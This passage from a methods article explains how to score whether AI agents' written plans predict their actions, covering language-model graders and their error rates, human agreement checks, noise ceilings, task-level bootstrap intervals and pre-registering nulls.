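The plans and traces in the repair example are strings of letters, which are easy to match. Real plans are prose, so a grader has to decide whether "check how dates are handled" predicted that the agent would open a particular file, and will sometimes be wrong. The agent might also have acted differently if it had run the task again. Both problems can distort a corrected score, and readers can't detect either from the score alone.

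### Language models as graders

Many evaluations leave these decisions to a language model. The Agent GPA framework, which Jia and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses a separate model grader for each kind of fault. The plan-adherence grader reads the trace, finds the plan in it and gives a score from 0 to 3. After the researchers merged the two middle scores, the grader matched a person's score on 86.4% of 59 test traces from a research agent. It was also fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.827 over five runs on the same traces.

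A consistent grader can still make the same mistake every time. Experts marked 281 errors in the test traces, and annotators attributed 65 of them to poor plan adherence. The grader caught 58 of those 65 but also flagged 53 of the other 216, according to Jia and colleagues' published rates. They think its true precision is higher than these counts suggest, because the experts overlooked some real errors.

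The result also depends on who checks the grader. The tool-calling grader's coverage was 96.9% when people judged whether it had caught the known errors, and 78.6% when a language model made the same judgement about the same prompts.

DeepEval's ready-made *Plan Adherence* metric uses a model to extract the task and the plan from the trace and then score how well the actions fit the plan. If the model finds no plan, the run passes with a score of 1. If an agent's runs with a visible plan average 0.60 but 20% of its runs have none, the reported average is 0.68. According to DeepEval, an unexpected perfect score usually means the agent's reasoning is missing from the trace. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by not using their plan graders on agents whose traces showed no plan. A grader of plan predictions should likewise leave out runs with no plan and report how many there were.

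The instructions can also change which plan the model grades a run against. Oota and colleagues used a model grader alongside their rule-based verifier, and told it to judge a run against the revised plan if the agent had replanned. That is reasonable for measuring adherence, but a grader that measures prediction should receive only the original plan.

### Checking a grader against people

Two people checked 100 ALFWorld runs for Oota and colleagues and agreed on only 71% of them (kappa 0.35). The verifier agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.31 and 0.34).

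Matching the agreement between two people is a low standard here, because one person isn't very reliable at this task. If each person's verdicts correlate with the truth at r, and their errors are independent, their verdicts correlate with each other at r². Treating kappa as a rough substitute for a correlation, we can estimate r from the kappa of 0.35 between two people as √0.35, or about 0.59. A perfect verifier would therefore have had a kappa of about 0.59 with each person. The actual figures imply that the verifier's correlation with the truth is about 0.55, which makes it about as reliable as one person.

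Single predictions may be easier to judge than whole plans, because one doubtful step can change the verdict on a whole plan. Two people who agreed on 95% of single steps would agree on every step of a six-step plan only 74% of the time. The 71% is therefore compatible with much better agreement on individual steps, which Oota and colleagues didn't measure.

Agreement between the two people also varied by model. Kappa was 0.42 for runs by Gemma-4-26B, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.19 for Qwen3.6-35B. The Qwen figure comes from only 18 runs, so it may be sampling noise. Still, a grader that is less accurate for one agent than for another can distort a comparison between them.

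People who check a grader should give their own verdict before they see the grader's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which may have influenced the human labels.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let q be the share of fulfilled predictions that the grader accepts, and f the share of unmet predictions that it wrongly accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the score such a grader will report on average:

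reported agreement = q × true agreement + f × (1 − true agreement)

Suppose the grader never misses a match, so q is 1. The share of predictions it rejects is then (1 − f) times the true share of unmet predictions, for both the real plans and the null. The corrected score can be written as

corrected score = 1 − (share rejected for real plans) / (share rejected for the null)

so the factor (1 − f) cancels. The table shows this for a true agreement of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.2, followed by three cases in which the errors don't cancel.

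| Grader | Raw agreement | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Accepts 30% of unmet predictions | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| Misses 20% of matches | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Accepts 30% of unmet predictions and misses 10% of matches | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Accepts 30% of unmet predictions in real plans but 10% in borrowed ones | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

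A uniformly lenient grader therefore inflates raw agreement but doesn't change the corrected score. DeepEval's default pass for missing plans also cancels out when the baseline is shuffled plans, because an empty plan scores 1 with every trace, but not when the baseline is a template, which is never missing. If real plans and the template both truly scored 0.60, and 20% of runs had no plan, the corrected score would be 0.2 instead of 0.

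Missed matches lower the corrected score, and they lower it more when the chance level is high. With a true agreement of 0.9 and a chance level of 0.8, the corrected score should be 0.5. If the grader misses 10% of matches, those values become 0.81 and 0.72, and the score falls to 0.32. This error may be common, because Jia and colleagues' grader seems to raise many false alarms about departures from the plan, which means rejecting steps the agent did carry out.

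This error can be repaired if q is known. Applying Lee and colleagues' correction to both the raw agreement and the chance level, and then simplifying, gives

corrected score = (raw agreement − chance level) / (q − chance level)

The fourth grader in the table accepts 90% of true matches, so its score becomes (0.60 − 0.42) / (0.90 − 0.42), or 0.375 again. The formula doesn't contain f, so people only need to check what share of truly fulfilled predictions the grader accepts.

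The repair works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on real and null plans. The last row of the table shows a case where the rates differ. A grader that is stricter with borrowed plans can even produce a positive score when real plans match no more often than borrowed ones. If the true match rate were 0.20 for both, the grader would report 0.44 for real plans and 0.28 for borrowed ones, giving a corrected score of 0.22.

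Such a bias is plausible because DeepEval's metric and Oota and colleagues' model grader both read the task along with the plan. A borrowed plan would not match the task, so a model might reject its steps because they are irrelevant, rather than because the agent did not carry them out. One precaution is to show the grader one prediction at a time with the trace, and to withhold the task and the source of the plan. Another is to include borrowed plans in the human check and estimate the grader's error rates on them separately.

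Graders' error rates vary with what they grade. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the model grader was wrong about 2.3% of items on MovieLens, a film catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the gap between how often a grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. On biology questions, one grader's gap was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, as an evaluator might do to save labelling. In one comparison, the truly better model got the lower corrected score, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

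Estimating the error rates also takes a fair number of labels. For a grader with q = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and a measured agreement of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that it would take about 200 hand-labelled examples to narrow the 95% interval for the true agreement to 0.1, even with unlimited test data. With only three labelled examples of one kind, the correction in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* produced error rates below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model grader flagged no defects in a batch of agent conversations where people confirmed 23, and no correction can recover the number of defects from a grader that never flags any.

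### The ceiling

Even with a perfect grader, no plan can reach 100% agreement if the agent varies from run to run. Suppose that at one point in a task the agent opens the documentation in 90% of runs and searches the code in the other 10%. The best fixed prediction is that it opens the documentation, which is right in 90% of runs, so 90% is the ceiling on agreement for any fixed prediction.

Two runs of the agent agree with each other less often than the ceiling on prediction accuracy, because the second run sometimes takes the unusual action and the best prediction never does. Both runs open the documentation 81% of the time and both search 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Repeat agreement is easy to measure, and it can be used to bound the ceiling. If two runs agree at rate a, the ceiling lies between a and √a, however many actions are possible. For 0.82, that is between 0.82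 and 0.91.

In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues measured repeat disagreement by running each agent twice with the same plan and comparing the first thing it looked up in each run, or how the run ended if it looked nothing up.

| Tasks and model | Disagreement, A-first plan | Disagreement, B-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, gpt-5.6-luna | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Retail, gpt-5.4-mini | 13.0% | 13.5% |
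| Airline, gpt-5.6-luna | 1.8% | 0% |
| Airline, gpt-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.4-mini | 5.6% | 18.1% |

For the least consistent case, the ceiling on this one choice is between 0.82 and 0.91. The 0% disagreement rate comes from 56 pairs of runs, and a true rate of up to about 5% could easily produce no disagreements in that many pairs. A grader also can't assume that agents that respond equally strongly to plans are equally consistent. Switching the plan's priority on AgentDojo shifted the two models' choices by nearly the same amount, but under the B-first plan, gpt-5.4-mini's runs disagreed with each other three times as often as gpt-5.6-luna's.

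These figures cover a single early choice. The ceiling will probably be lower for later steps, because one unusual action can change everything after it. The ceiling also depends on the matching rule. If the best prediction for each of six steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the ceiling is 0.90 when the rule gives partial credit and 0.53 when every step must match.

Estimating the ceiling directly requires several runs per task. The grader finds the most common action in some of the runs and checks how often it occurs in the others. Using the same runs for both steps overestimates the ceiling. If two actions are equally likely, for example, the true ceiling is 50%, but the best prediction chosen from two runs would match those same runs 75% of the time on average.

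Blandfort and Pawar calculated a similar limit for their forecasts of how often models behave in certain ways. They measured each rate from a limited number of samples, so even a perfect forecast would not correlate perfectly with the measurements. They simulated pairs of repeat measurements from the observed rates and calculated how well each pair correlated. The limit is the square root of that correlation, because both measurements in a pair contain noise but a perfect forecast does not.

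The analysis excluded 15 of the 108 pairings of model and evaluation. In nine, the model never showed the behaviour, and in six the repeat measurements correlated below 0.5. The exclusions depended only on the measured behaviour, so they couldn't favour one forecasting method over another. In the remaining pairings, the median forecast a model made about itself after seeing the exact test items reached 27% of its ceiling, compared with 36% for forecasts about AI agents in general. Measurement noise therefore doesn't explain the poor self-forecasts.

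A corrected score can use the ceiling in the same way:

ceiling-adjusted score = (raw agreement − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level)

A score of 1 now means that the plans did as well as any fixed prediction could. In the repair example, the plans matched 0.875 of steps and the template matched 0.6875, which gives an ordinary corrected score of 0.60. The adjusted score would be 0.71 with a ceiling of 0.95 and 0.88 with a ceiling of 0.90, so a small error in the ceiling changes the score a lot. A grader who mistakenly used a repeat agreement of 0.82 as the ceiling would get a score of 1.42, which looks impossible.

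A score above 1 can also be genuine. Suppose an agent picks one of two routes at random, writes it down as its plan and follows it. No fixed prediction could be right more than half the time, but the agent's plans would always be right. The ceiling applies to one plan compared with many runs, so the grader should keep the plan fixed, rerun the task and average the plan's agreement over those runs.

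The adjustment can also give an erratic agent a misleadingly high score. With a chance level of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.60, plans that match 58% of the time get an adjusted score of 0.80, compared with an ordinary corrected score of 0.16. A supervisor who relied on those plans would be wrong about 42% of the steps. The adjusted score is useful for judging how good the plans are given the agent's inconsistency, but it should appear beside the ordinary score, with the ceiling stated.

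### Resampling tasks instead of steps

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks. A program randomly draws tasks from the set, with replacement, until it has as many as the set contains, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the score on this resample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

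The program should resample whole tasks because the steps within one task are not independent. An agent that misreads a request may get every step of its plan wrong. Suppose there are 100 tasks with six predictions each, 80% of the predictions match, and the outcomes of two predictions in the same task correlate at 0.3. The 600 predictions then contain about as much information as 240 independent ones. Resampling single steps would give a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points when it should be about ±5.

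Tasks can come in groups, such as repairs to the same program. Li and colleagues had 96 retail tasks but only 44 customers, so they resampled customers and kept all of each customer's tasks and runs together. AgentDojo has only four simulated environments, too few to resample sensibly, so they reported those results without intervals.

Additional runs of the same tasks reduce the standard error less than additional tasks do. If agreement has a standard deviation of 0.2 between tasks and another 0.2 between runs of the same task, 50 tasks run once give a standard error of 0.040. Running each task ten times reduces it to 0.030, but 100 tasks run once give 0.028 with a fifth as many total runs.

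The program must also recalculate the chance level in every resample. A resample with many routine tasks raises the agreement of both real plans and null plans, so a fixed chance level would be too low for it. In the repair example, suppose the program draws task 1 three times and task 2 once. The real plans match 15 of 16 steps and the template matches 14, so the corrected score is 0.50. With the chance level held at its original 0.6875, the score would be 0.80.

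If a resample contains the same task twice, the program must not treat one copy's plan and the other copy's trace as a shuffled pair, because both come from the same task. A frequency predictor must likewise leave out every copy of the task it is predicting.

If a result has been corrected for the grader's errors, its interval should include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is an example. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs. Its bootstrap resampled both the papers and the error rates.

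### When the chance level is close to 1

A corrected score becomes unstable as the chance level approaches 1, because a small error in the chance level then changes the denominator by a large fraction. If raw agreement is 0.75 and the chance level is 0.50, the score is 0.50, and raising the chance level by 0.01 lowers the score only to 0.49. If raw agreement is 0.99 and the chance level is 0.98, the score is again 0.50, but the same increase lowers it to 0.

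In the repair example, there are 256 equally likely ways to draw four tasks from four with replacement. One draws task 1 every time, and its score is undefined because the template matches every step. The score is 0 in 15 others and 1 in another 15, so the 95% interval for the score of 0.60 runs from 0 to 1.

For the same reason, the grader should calculate one score from the totals rather than average the scores of separate tasks. Against the template, the first task's score is undefined and the other three are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the four have no average. When the chance level is high, raw agreement minus the chance level is a safer main result. It is 0.1875 in the example and stays defined in every resample.

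An interval can also look too precise. Li and colleagues reversed the order of customers' records and estimated how much the order changed the effect of switching plans. In five of the six pairings of model and domain, the interval ran from 0 to 0 because every task showed the same effect in both orders. They point out that this describes only the observed runs and doesn't prove that the agents never vary.

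### Choosing the null in advance

A bootstrap interval doesn't account for the grader's freedom to choose the analysis. The repair agent's plans score 0.84 when steps must match by position and the null is random letters, but 0 when only the order counts and the null is another model's plans. A grader who computed every combination and reported a favourable one could draw almost any conclusion. The grader should therefore choose the matching rule, the null and the rules for excluding runs before seeing the scores. A null added later can still be informative, as Oota and colleagues' shuffles of planning styles were, but the report should label it as exploratory.

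Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings and wrote down their claims using one set of conditions, then tested them once on a held-out set. Three of the outcomes they had written down did not hold. In the first set, models had also seemed to have an advantage in predicting themselves on a test of misuse under pressure and a test of factual capability. On the held-out conditions, this advantage was −0.11 for misuse and +0.03 for capability.

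They also decided in advance what they could conclude from each possible interval, with a margin of 0.05 for a negligible advantage. If the whole interval lay between −0.05 and +0.05, they could call two methods equivalent. If the upper end was below +0.05 but the lower end was outside the margin, they could say only that any advantage was small. If the upper end reached +0.05, they had to call the result inconclusive. The interval for asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general was −0.10 to +0.03, which showed that any advantage was small but not that the two questions were equivalent.
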